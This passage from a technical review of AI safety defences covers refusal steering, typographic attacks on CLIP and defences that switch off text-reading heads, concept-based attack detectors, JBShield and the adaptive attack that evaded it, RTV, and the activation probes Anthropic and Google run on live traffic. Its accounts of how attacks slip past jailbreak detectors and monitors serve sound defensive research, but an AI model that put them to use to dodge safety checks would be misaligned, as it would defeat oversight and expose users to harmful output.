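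MARS had almost no effect on scores for exam-style questions in four of the models, but Qwen3.5 9B's score on one test fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The same model refused to caption only 0.6% of safe images. A low over-refusal rate on one kind of harmless input therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well on others.

### Attackers who respond to the steering

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. The main tests of MARS used existing image and video benchmarks, and the main test of ASGuard used one known way of rewording requests. Shen and colleagues also ran three attack methods that search for new prompts while Jailbreak Antidote is active. The table gives attack success rates without and with steering.

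| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 54% / 17% | 22% / 9% | 33% / 14% |
| Llama-2 13B | 30% / 14% | 15% / 7% | 24% / 13% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27% / 7% | 11% / 5% | 22% / 9% |

Steering helped in every case, but 5% to 9% of these attacks still succeeded against Llama-3 8B, compared with an average of 0.6% for the fixed prompts.

CC-Delta did much worse against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt after seeing the target's replies. Without steering, the four models had safety scores between 17 and 22. When no measure of usefulness was allowed to fall by more than 10 points, CC-Delta raised the safety scores only to between 25 and 36. With a 25-point limit, they rose to between 34 and 68.

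These attacks respond to the steered model, but they don't deliberately use the direction or features that the defence relies on. An attacker who knew those could look for prompts that cause harmful answers despite the steering, or that keep a conditional method from acting. Shen and colleagues say that attackers who exploit the adjustment remain an open problem.

Steering can also weaken safety by accident, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that even random directions can make models comply with harmful requests.

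Steering, like a detector, doesn't constrain someone who runs their own copy of a model, because they can leave it out or undo it. They can also reverse it. When Shen and colleagues made the steering strength negative, the vector that had protected the models made them less safe than without steering.

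## Protecting image models by switching off misleading features

Some defences for image models remove a concept that misleads the model, whereas steering a language model towards refusal strengthens a useful one. The best-studied misleading concept is written text. If someone puts a word in a picture, the model may name the word instead of the object. Many image tasks don't need reading, so a developer can switch off the parts of the network that recognise text and lose little performance on those tasks.

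### How a word overrides a picture

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, matches images with text. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training on images and captions teaches the two encoders to give matching pairs similar lists. To label a picture $I$, CLIP compares it with a sentence $t$ for each possible label, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

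$$\text{sim}(I, t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I) \cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\| \, \|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

Here $M_{\text{image}}$ and $M_{\text{text}}$ are the two encoders. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.30 for "cat" and 0.20 for "goose". If writing "goose" on the photograph changes the scores to 0.25 and 0.31, CLIP labels the cat a goose.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to an image of the word "spider". That neuron's activation alone doesn't indicate to the rest of the network whether the picture contains the subject or its name. Another neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and OpenAI used the string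 to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

In a typographic attack, text placed in an image causes a model to misclassify it. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, and the model gives "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. In another, the word "pizza" is added to a photograph of a chihuahua, and the model gives "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. An attacker needs a pen and an idea of what the model might misread, but no access to the model's weights or activations.

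Those models are now old, but larger systems, such as image generators and chat models that accept pictures, still build on image encoders of this kind. Most later versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a class token, which becomes the output. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, so a word written in the picture can change the label only if attention passes information about it to the class token.

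### Suppressing text features with an SAE

One way to remove the word is to find the SAE features that represent writing and set them to zero. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this in the last layer of a small CLIP model, using an SAE with 49,152 features.

They ran the model on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and again on the same photographs with a misleading word added. They kept every feature whose average activation was more than 1 higher when the word was present. This applies the difference-in-means calculation to one feature at a time. To catch text features that the comparison had missed, they also added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already chosen. The final set contained 495 features, about 1% of the total.

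The team compared the result with Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023. Defense-Prefix learns a token and inserts it before the class name in the text encoder's input sentence. It does not change the image encoder, so a developer can use both defences together. The table shows the share of attacked photographs that the model labelled correctly.

| Benchmark | No defence | Defense-Prefix | SAE | Both |
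|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| PAINT | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disentangling | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Suppressing the features lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues describe the method as state of the art on PAINT, but PAINT has only 110 pictures, so a lead of 0.01 is about one picture. Combining the two defences worked better than using either alone only on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 pictures. On the other two benchmarks, the defences may mostly correct the same mistakes.

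The choice of layer may also have limited the method. For text in images, the team applied it only at the last layer, where the class token already contains information about the word. When they used SAEs to make CLIP ignore hair colour in classifying faces and backgrounds in classifying birds, they got the best results from layers before the last.

### Finding where the word enters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where the class token picks up the misleading word. At every layer of five open CLIP models, they trained one linear probe on the class token to predict the object and another to predict the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and passed 99% at the final layer of every model. Both probes tended to improve after attention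 steps and get worse after MLP steps, so the team looked for the source of the word information among the attention heads.

They scored each head by how much of its attention to image patches went to patches with writing. They added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs so that they knew which patches contained text. If the class token in one head gives 0.6 of its attention to patches, including 0.45 to patches with writing, the head scores 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 on that picture. In the smallest model, only a few heads scored unusually high. All were in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved sharply only after the layers that contained them.

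Dyslexify switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. It skips a head if removing it doesn't improve accuracy on attacked pictures. It stops when accuracy on clean pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten skips in a row. To switch a head off, it sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero and leaves the patch tokens unchanged. It selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest.

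A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so the evidence by layer needed a causal test. Hufe and colleagues varied how much attention the selected heads gave to the class token and rescaled the rest. If a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.5 to patches with writing and 0.3 to other patches, raising the class token's share to 0.6 reduces the others to 0.25 and 0.15. Raising it to 1 cuts off the patches. The attack weakened as the class token's share rose and strengthened as it fell, so these heads carry the written word into the output.

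On the three benchmarks above, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 changed by between −0.7 and +0.6 points. The largest loss on any clean test was 1.7 points, for one model classifying types of aircraft. On that model, Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT, but did much worse on Disentangling (60.6% against 82.8%).

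The team also tested a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one set of melanoma pictures, adding words to the images cut the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. On HAM10k, which has seven possible diagnoses, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5%, and Dyslexify raised it only to 24.4%.

A much simpler defence uses an ordinary text detector to find text and blurs it before the picture reaches CLIP. On ImageNet-100 with added words, blurring beat Dyslexify in all five models, by between 2 and 11 points, and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify alters the model once and adds no computation afterwards. That is an advantage, but on this evidence a developer who cares only about accuracy has little reason to prefer Dyslexify. The comparison used words that software had added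 in three standard fonts, so it doesn't show how well blurring would work on handwriting.

### Finding the heads with fewer labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures because it checks accuracy each time it switches off an attention head. It also ranks heads by which parts of a picture they attend to, but a head can attend to writing without including information about the word in its output. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks heads by the features in their output.

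They trained a relative of the SAE on each attention step in the last fifth of the layers. It breaks down each head's output separately, so every feature belongs to one head, and then combines the features to predict what the whole attention step adds to the residual stream. They used two scores to identify the heads whose features represent writing.

The Clarity Score needs no labels. It takes the $N$ pictures that activate a feature $c$ most and averages the cosine similarity between their CLIP encodings $e_1, \dots, e_N$:

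$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A feature scores high when the pictures it responds to look alike, as they do for a feature for mallards. A feature for writing scores low because it responds to book covers, watermarks and product labels, which have little else in common. In one model, two example features for writing scored 0.23 and 0.27, while two for objects scored 0.70 and 0.72.

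The second score, text attribution, uses unlabelled pictures with words added in a known place. It measures how much a feature would strengthen if the head attended more to the words, and does the same for the rest of the picture. The score is the words' share of the total, so values of 0.9 for the words and 0.1 for the rest give 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Choosing a cut-off for this score required a small set of synthetic attacks. The two scores largely identified the same late heads as handling text.

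At test time, the selected heads attend only to the class token, as in the last step of the worked example for Dyslexify. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over five CLIP models.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
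| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for one model on the small Disentangling benchmark. Gains on RTA-100, which has about 1,000 pictures, were between 10 and 22 points. The lead over Dyslexify is less certain than it looks in the table, because Liu and colleagues produced the Dyslexify row by rerunning the method themselves. Hufe and colleagues' published figures average 72.2% on PAINT, slightly above both new methods.

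The choice of heads matters in these models. When the team switched off the same number of late heads at random, 20 times per model, the average effect on accuracy for attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points on average. The special network for breaking down heads matters less, although the Clarity Score depends on it. In both models where the team compared the two methods, a direct measurement that doesn't use the network ranked heads better than text attribution did.

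Switching off the heads selected by the Clarity Score lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1 point on average, but by 3.3 points in the largest model. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss by switching off each selected head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. The loss in the largest model shrank to 0.4 points, but the average gain on Disentangling fell from 36.8 to 31.2 points. The team set the threshold by maximising accuracy on attacked pictures, so this version does need labels.

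These CLIP models all date from before 2025, and the benefit almost disappears on newer chat models that accept pictures. Liu and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families on questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2.4 points in the Gemma and Qwen models and hardly changed in the InternVL models. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. Hufe and colleagues had warned that such models also use the patch tokens, which can still carry information about the writing after the class token is edited. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads for every token, but the gains were still small.

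### What a model loses when it can't read

Clean accuracy on photographs of animals and aircraft is a poor guide to performance on tasks where the writing matters. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss in reading ability by asking CLIP to pick the right word for a picture of text from a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% in the largest. Across all five models and two list lengths, the loss was between about 8 and 30 percentage points. They say their altered models don't suit applications that need to read.

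Liu and colleagues expect their method to impair reading in a similar way but didn't measure this, and the main results from Joseph and colleagues don't include a reading test either. The conditional version protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it is unlikely to help much with reading, because it switches the heads off when there is text to read.

Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. A model that classifies photographs of skin lesions probably doesn't need to read text, but a content filter that has to detect threatening slogans on posters does. An operator could run the original model alongside the altered one, but would then have to decide which output to use when they disagree.

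### Attacks that use something other than writing

These defences work because a typographic attack depends on one identifiable kind of information, text, which the network collects in a small number of heads or features. Other attacks on image models don't have to use those heads or features. For example, the faint alteration that made a model label a panda as a gibbon contains no letters. If it works through features that overlap with the wrong class, as the superposition account suggests, switching off 495 text features leaves more than 48,000 others that an attacker could use. An attacker could also activate multimodal neurons without text, since the one that responds to "$$$" also responds to a picture of a piggy bank.

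In principle, a developer could repeat the process for another misleading concept, but only if they knew the concept in advance and the classifier could work without it. Few concepts are as dispensable as writing. A classifier that ignored fur or wheels would be of little use, so attacks that insert features of ordinary objects require other defences, such as detectors for altered images.

None of the three defences has been tested against an attacker who knew which parts of the model were switched off. Joseph and colleagues tested theirs on three benchmarks that already existed. Hufe and colleagues accept that testing against adaptive attacks is standard practice, but argue that it isn't feasible for Dyslexify because nobody can use gradients to optimise written text against it. This argument is unconvincing because an attacker can also work by trial and error, as PAIR does against language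 models, and because Hufe and colleagues themselves warn that people could use their findings to strengthen typographic attacks.

Liu and colleagues are more open about the gap. They found that scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and a similar ranking in another (0.79). The heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing in general, so a new word or font probably wouldn't get past the defence. But they didn't test writing that looks unlike ordinary print, or attacks that rely on heads left switched on, and they list both as plausible weaknesses. The conditional version adds another weakness, because an attack that keeps a head's output within its normal range would leave that head on.

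### Removing concepts from image generators

Developers can also use SAE features to stop an image generator from drawing an unwanted concept. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. *SAeUron* (2025) trains an SAE on the model's activations and suppresses the features associated with the concept at each step. This slows generation by about 10%, and removal is less accurate for concepts the SAE never saw in training. Removal is difficult partly because generators spread a concept over many entangled activations, as *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out. *SAEmnesia* trains its SAE with supervision, while *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains the features to separate by concept. *SAeUron* reports the best results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for concept removal, and claims robustness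 to adversarial attacks. That claim assumes the SAE is in place, and as with steering, anyone who runs their own copy of the generator can leave it out. Even with the SAE in place, a prompt could still succeed if it reached the concept through features the method hadn't selected.

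## Detecting attacks from the concepts they activate

A detector can help against attacks that use features a classifier needs, because it doesn't disable those features. It only has to check whether the concepts active inside the network fit the network's answer. For example, the label "zebra" is suspicious if nothing in the classifier's activations suggests stripes.

Researchers tried this idea on image classifiers between 2017 and 2019. Those networks are now outdated, and the best-known detectors failed when other researchers attacked them. Some jailbreak detectors have since failed in the same way.

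### Concepts that don't fit the label

TCAV is a 2017 method that measures how a concept such as "striped" affects a prediction such as "zebra". Its developers also suggested using concept directions to detect attacks. They made a classifier mistake two kinds of image for zebras, one essentially random noise and the other photographs of other things with changes too faint to see. In both cases, the pattern of concept scores differed from the pattern for real zebras. An operator could therefore record the usual pattern for each class and look more closely at images that depart from it.

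The researchers warned that this might not be enough for a defence. Their score also describes a set of pictures, so flagging individual pictures would need a different measure.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, built a detector that judges one image at a time. Their classifier compares parts of an image with a set of prototypes, each with its own picture. If someone alters a photograph of a frog so that the classifier labels it a truck, the most active prototype should be a truck. A second network compares the photograph with that prototype's picture and raises an alarm if they seem to belong to different classes. The detector beat earlier ones on standard sets of small images, but the second network could also be attacked.

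In *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), Tao, Ma and colleagues applied the idea to face recognition. In their example, faint changes to a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher made a network identify her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same, so the network must have relied on something else. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025), the method assumes that accurate predictions should rely on features people can understand.

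The team used two tests to find the neurons tied to each facial feature. For the nose, they first replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and kept the neurons that changed by more than the median for their layer. They then copied the original nose onto other faces, and kept the neurons that changed by no more than the median. For example, a neuron counts as a nose neuron if it changes by 0.8 in the first test, where the median is 0.3, and by 0.1 in the second, where the median is 0.5. The team needed only ten photographs, and found fewer than 20 neurons per feature in any layer.

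The detector then runs the photograph through two copies of the network. One is unchanged. The other multiplies the activations of the chosen neurons by at least 1.15 and reduces large activations in the rest. If the two copies identify different people, the detector flags the photograph. It caught an average of 94% of attacks across seven kinds, and wrongly flagged 9.9% of unaltered photographs. A rival method caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

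Some of the team's other results raise doubts about why the detector worked. When they left out the nose neurons, detection hardly changed, but the false positive rate rose to 27.4%. Weakening the other neurons without strengthening the chosen ones also caught most attacks. The altered photographs may have been close to the boundary between two labels, where almost any disturbance changes the answer. In that case, the detector would have measured how fragile an answer was more than whether facial features supported it.

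### How the image detectors fared

Earlier work had already given reason for caution about such results. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who didn't know there was a detector, attackers who knew its type but not its parameters, and attackers who knew everything about it.

All ten detectors failed against fully informed attackers. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use.

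One of the ten detectors read activations from an inner layer, as later jailbreak detectors do. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack not designed to evade the detector, the best version caught 81% but flagged 28% of unaltered images. A fully informed attacker evaded it with images that looked the same as the originals. Attackers who lacked the detector's parameters got past it in 84% to 98% of attempts.

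Another detector relied on a quirk of its test images, a standard set of handwritten digits. The pixels around the edge of these images are almost always zero, and the detector had learned to pick up the slight changes that typical attacks make to them. The difference between clean and attacked images disappeared on colour photographs, which have no such blank edge. Concept directions built from two contrasting sets of inputs can also pick up quirks of the data.

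A failed attack can also make a detector look stronger than it is. One detector caught 60% of the images from the first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed against it, but a better attack evaded it.

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) then tested the face detector and concluded that it was not robust. He designed his attack using only the original network, without trying to evade the detector. The detector caught none of the resulting images, though it did flag some unaltered photographs.

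The 0% figure depends on how Carlini counted. He kept trying until an image fooled both copies of the network, which took a median of 25 attempts. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that this method considers only the cases the detector misses. It also reports that the detector is very sensitive to its settings, and that it still works against Carlini's attack with different settings.

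The objection has some force for a service that sees every attempt, because a run of rejected photographs would be a warning. It has less force if the attacker has a copy of the detector and can discard failed attempts in private. Also, if new settings stop an attack that was not designed to evade the detector, that is little evidence that they would stop one designed for those settings.

### JBShield

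*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) applied concept detection to language models. It proposed that the model still represents a jailbreak request as harmful, which activates a "toxic" concept, but that the jailbreak also activates a second concept that pushes the model to comply. This fits the finding behind Latent Guard that a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

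To find the toxic direction, the team randomly paired 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and took the single direction that best accounts for the differences. They found the jailbreak direction in the same way, using jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. Each direction comes from the last token at the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most.

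JBShield gives each new prompt two scores:

$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, v_{\text{toxic}}), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos(h' - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, v_{\text{jailbreak}})$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the prompt's activations at the two chosen layers, each $\mu$ is the average activation for a group of example prompts, and each $v$ is a concept direction. A high toxic score means the prompt differs from harmless prompts in the same way harmful prompts do.

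The team also listed the words that each direction most favours in the model's output. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction for plain harmful prompts favours "caution" and "warning", and several jailbreak directions favour "sure". Other directions fit the theory less well. The toxic direction for jailbreaks translated into Zulu favours "translate", and the jailbreak direction for requests written in Base64, a text encoding, favours "decode". These words describe the prompt's format, so the scores may partly measure format.

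When JBShield flags a prompt, it also corrects the model's activations by adding the toxic direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction. The size of each change is the average gap between two groups of example prompts along that direction. For example, if harmful prompts average 5 along the toxic direction and harmless ones average 2, the correction adds 3. The model can then write its own safe answer instead of returning a fixed message.

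Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on nine kinds of jailbreak. Detection accuracy averaged 95%, and correction lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to less than 3%. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 2%. For the main detection tests, they set up a detector for each kind of jailbreak using 30 examples of that kind. In Mistral-7B, a detector set up with one kind usually worked on others, but performed poorly in tests involving one indirect kind.

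### The effect of requiring two scores

JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, and four prompts receive these invented scores:

| Prompt | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request inside a role-play | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Harmless role-play about a detective | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Plain harmful request | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
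| Harmful request in mild words inside a role-play | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |

A detector that used only the jailbreak score would wrongly flag the detective story. Requiring a high toxic score as well prevents this false alarm but also lets the last prompt through. The plain harmful request passes too, but the model should refuse it without the detector's help.

The same trade-off affects error rates. Suppose each score reaches its threshold for 10% of harmless prompts and 90% of jailbreaks, and that the two scores make their errors independently. Requiring both scores to reach their thresholds then lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but raises the share of missed jailbreaks from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Both changes are smaller if the scores tend to be wrong on the same prompts. The requirement also helps attackers, who need to keep only one score low.

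The toxic score's benefit varied greatly between models. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on 850 harmless prompts written in the form of a jailbreak. It passed 91% to 97% of them in three models but flagged about 81% in Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. They call this a slight decline in performance, but the toxic score did little to prevent false alarms in those two models.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

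Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks that took JBShield into account. None succeeded against Llama-3 8B. One succeeded in 14% of attempts against Mistral-7B, and another in 18% against Vicuna-7B. The paper's text gives an average success rate of 0.4% for the latter attack, but its detailed results average 3.6%.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tested the defence on Llama-3 8B again, using a stronger adaptive attack that needs white-box access. The attack's success rate against JBShield's detector averaged 46.2% across five versions and was 53.4% for the best one. Against the full system, which includes the correction, success reached 30.7%.

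The detector missed nearly all the attack prompts because it required both scores to reach their thresholds. The jailbreak score did so for every attack prompt, but the toxic score did so for about 1% at most. Using the jailbreak score alone would have flagged all the attack prompts, but with more false alarms.

The success rates seem to count only requests for which the attack produced a candidate prompt. In the best case, it produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so it worked on about 47 of the 100 against the detector and 27 against the full system. Derya and Sunar also repeated the attack on versions of JBShield set up again with 10 to 50 examples per group. It still succeeded in 43.6% to 64.1% of cases against the detector and 26.4% to 38.0% against the full system.

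With the full system, the best attack's success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%. This is puzzling because JBShield is supposed to correct activations only after its detector raises an alarm, and these attacks triggered almost no alarms. One explanation is that Derya and Sunar applied the correction to every attack prompt. If so, JBShield as designed would perform worse than it did in this test.

Both teams tested attacks designed against JBShield, so the difference between 0% and 46.2% probably comes from the quality of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner had found the same with image detectors.

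### Reading more than one layer

JBShield reads each concept at a single layer, but an attack may leave traces at others. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for such traces in eight models. They reduced the activations for many prompts to a few shared patterns and trained a classifier at each layer to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. When a new prompt looked like a jailbreak at certain layers, the model skipped those layers.

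Kadali and Papalexakis tested this on a version of Llama-3.1 8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals couldn't explain the result. Skipping layers blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. The patterns also separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in base models, which have had no safety training, so the classifiers may respond partly to how jailbreaks are written. They also caution that a layer where the prompts separate well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak to work.

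Derya and Sunar built their replacement for JBShield, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), after studying how the model's representations of their attack prompts changed between layers. At layer 18 of Llama-3 8B, the attack prompts' readings along the refusal direction fell between those of harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, the last layer, they had moved towards the harmful ones. Ordinary prompts were more consistent from layer to layer.

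RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers, for each of the last five tokens. This gives 3 × 5 = 15 readings per prompt. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual that combination of readings is:

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

Here $f$ is the list of readings and $\mu$ is the average list for a group of prompts. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each reading varies within the group and how closely the readings vary together. With only one reading, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between that reading and the average.

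Two readings are enough to show why the relationship between them matters. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. One prompt is 0.1 above average on both readings. Another is 0.1 above average on the first and 0.1 below on the second. In both prompts, each reading is one standard deviation from its average, so neither reading is unusual by itself. The Mahalanobis distances are

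$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 1.6 + 1}{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 1.05 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{1 + 1.6 + 1}{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 3.16$$

The second prompt is three times as far from the average because its readings move in opposite directions.

RTV calculates a prompt's distance from the harmless group and from the harmful group, and uses the smaller distance as its score. In the main test, the threshold was about 4.7. A prompt at distances of 7.5 and 7.1 would score 7.1, so RTV would flag it as unlike either group. A plain harmful request would normally pass because it resembles other harmful requests, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it.

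The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar used 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts to set it up, and 20 of each worked almost as well. With 10 of each, it caught 79.3% of the attack prompts.

### What RTV catches and misses

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. It caught all 164 when the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them when the rate was 1%. Companies that run probes on live traffic may need an even lower false positive rate.

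RTV did less well on some older attacks. The table compares the share of prompts each detector classified correctly on Llama-3 8B.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| New attack on JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 91% | 96% |
| Five other kinds | 97–100% | 100% |

JBShield had an advantage on the older attacks because its designers had set it up with 30 examples of each kind. Its figures also match those Zhang and colleagues published, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same prompts. RTV's weakest result was on PAIR, whose prompts read like natural language and produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar think any detector based on activations would have difficulty with such prompts.

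They also tested two adaptive attacks on RTV, assuming an attacker with white-box access who knew the detector's averages and threshold. The better attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and the other on 4. The better one took 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. Counted the same way, the best attack on JBShield's detector succeeded on about 47 of 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar argue that RTV is hard to evade because an attacker has two conflicting aims, to suppress refusal and to keep the readings looking harmless. But the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied in Qwen 1.8B achieved both at the last token. The conflict may arise in the additional readings that RTV takes, which cover several layers and tokens.

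The test may also have been weaker than intended. The formula printed for the attacks on RTV appears to work against one of their stated aims. If the software followed that formula, the 7% figure is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could do. Most attempts used nearly all the computation they were allowed, while the successful ones finished much sooner. Derya and Sunar infer that the successes came from requests that already resembled harmless ones.

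The team that designed RTV ran all these tests, and only on Llama-3 8B, a model from 2024. The attacks could change only the words of a prompt. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who altered the numbers that represent the words inside the model and so evaded Mahalanobis detectors that read activations directly. Derya and Sunar leave open whether RTV would withstand that kind of attack. JBShield's designers also reported their own result, 0% on the same model, and it didn't hold when another team tested it, so an independent test of RTV would be much stronger evidence than the 7%.

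## Activation probes in deployed language models

RTV and JBShield are research prototypes, but at least two large developers already run simpler detectors on their customers' messages. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, both use probes to look for misuse and described their methods in January 2026. A deployed detector has to check every message, so it must use very little compute and rarely flag ordinary users.

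### What a probe costs

A model has to compute its activations anyway in order to write an answer, so a linear probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the cost for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 = 376{,}832$$

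That is about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is more than 20,000 times as many.

The saving comes with less flexibility, because a probe works only with the activations of the model it was built for, while a separate classifier can check text from any model.

### The classifiers that came before

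Anthropic's earlier defence used two language models as classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may discuss. The rules in this case covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Testers got past this defence because neither classifier received the whole exchange. A harmful request can be hard to recognise from the prompt alone, and a disguised answer can look harmless without the prompt that explains it. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two figures worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability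 less.

Anthropic then switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the answer together while the model is still writing. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, the team added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed on only the exchanges it flagged as suspicious, about 10% of the total. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it had to process every exchange, so the team replaced it with the probe.

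### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The probe computes a score $z_t$ at every token $t$, because users see an answer as the model writes it and a score computed only at the end would come too late. The probe's input at each token is the activations from all layers, joined into one list. A score above zero means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not.

A single token can score high by accident, so during training the team averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

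$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, so the single high score does not cause a false alarm. If 16 tokens in a row score 3, the average is 3. In deployment, the software instead blends each new score into a running average, so it needs to store only one number.

Training the probe is hard because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns to weapons. The opening is then labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. An ordinary training loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

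Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe's score is high:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t u_t \, \ell(y, \bar{z}_t), \qquad u_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(\bar{z}_s)}$$

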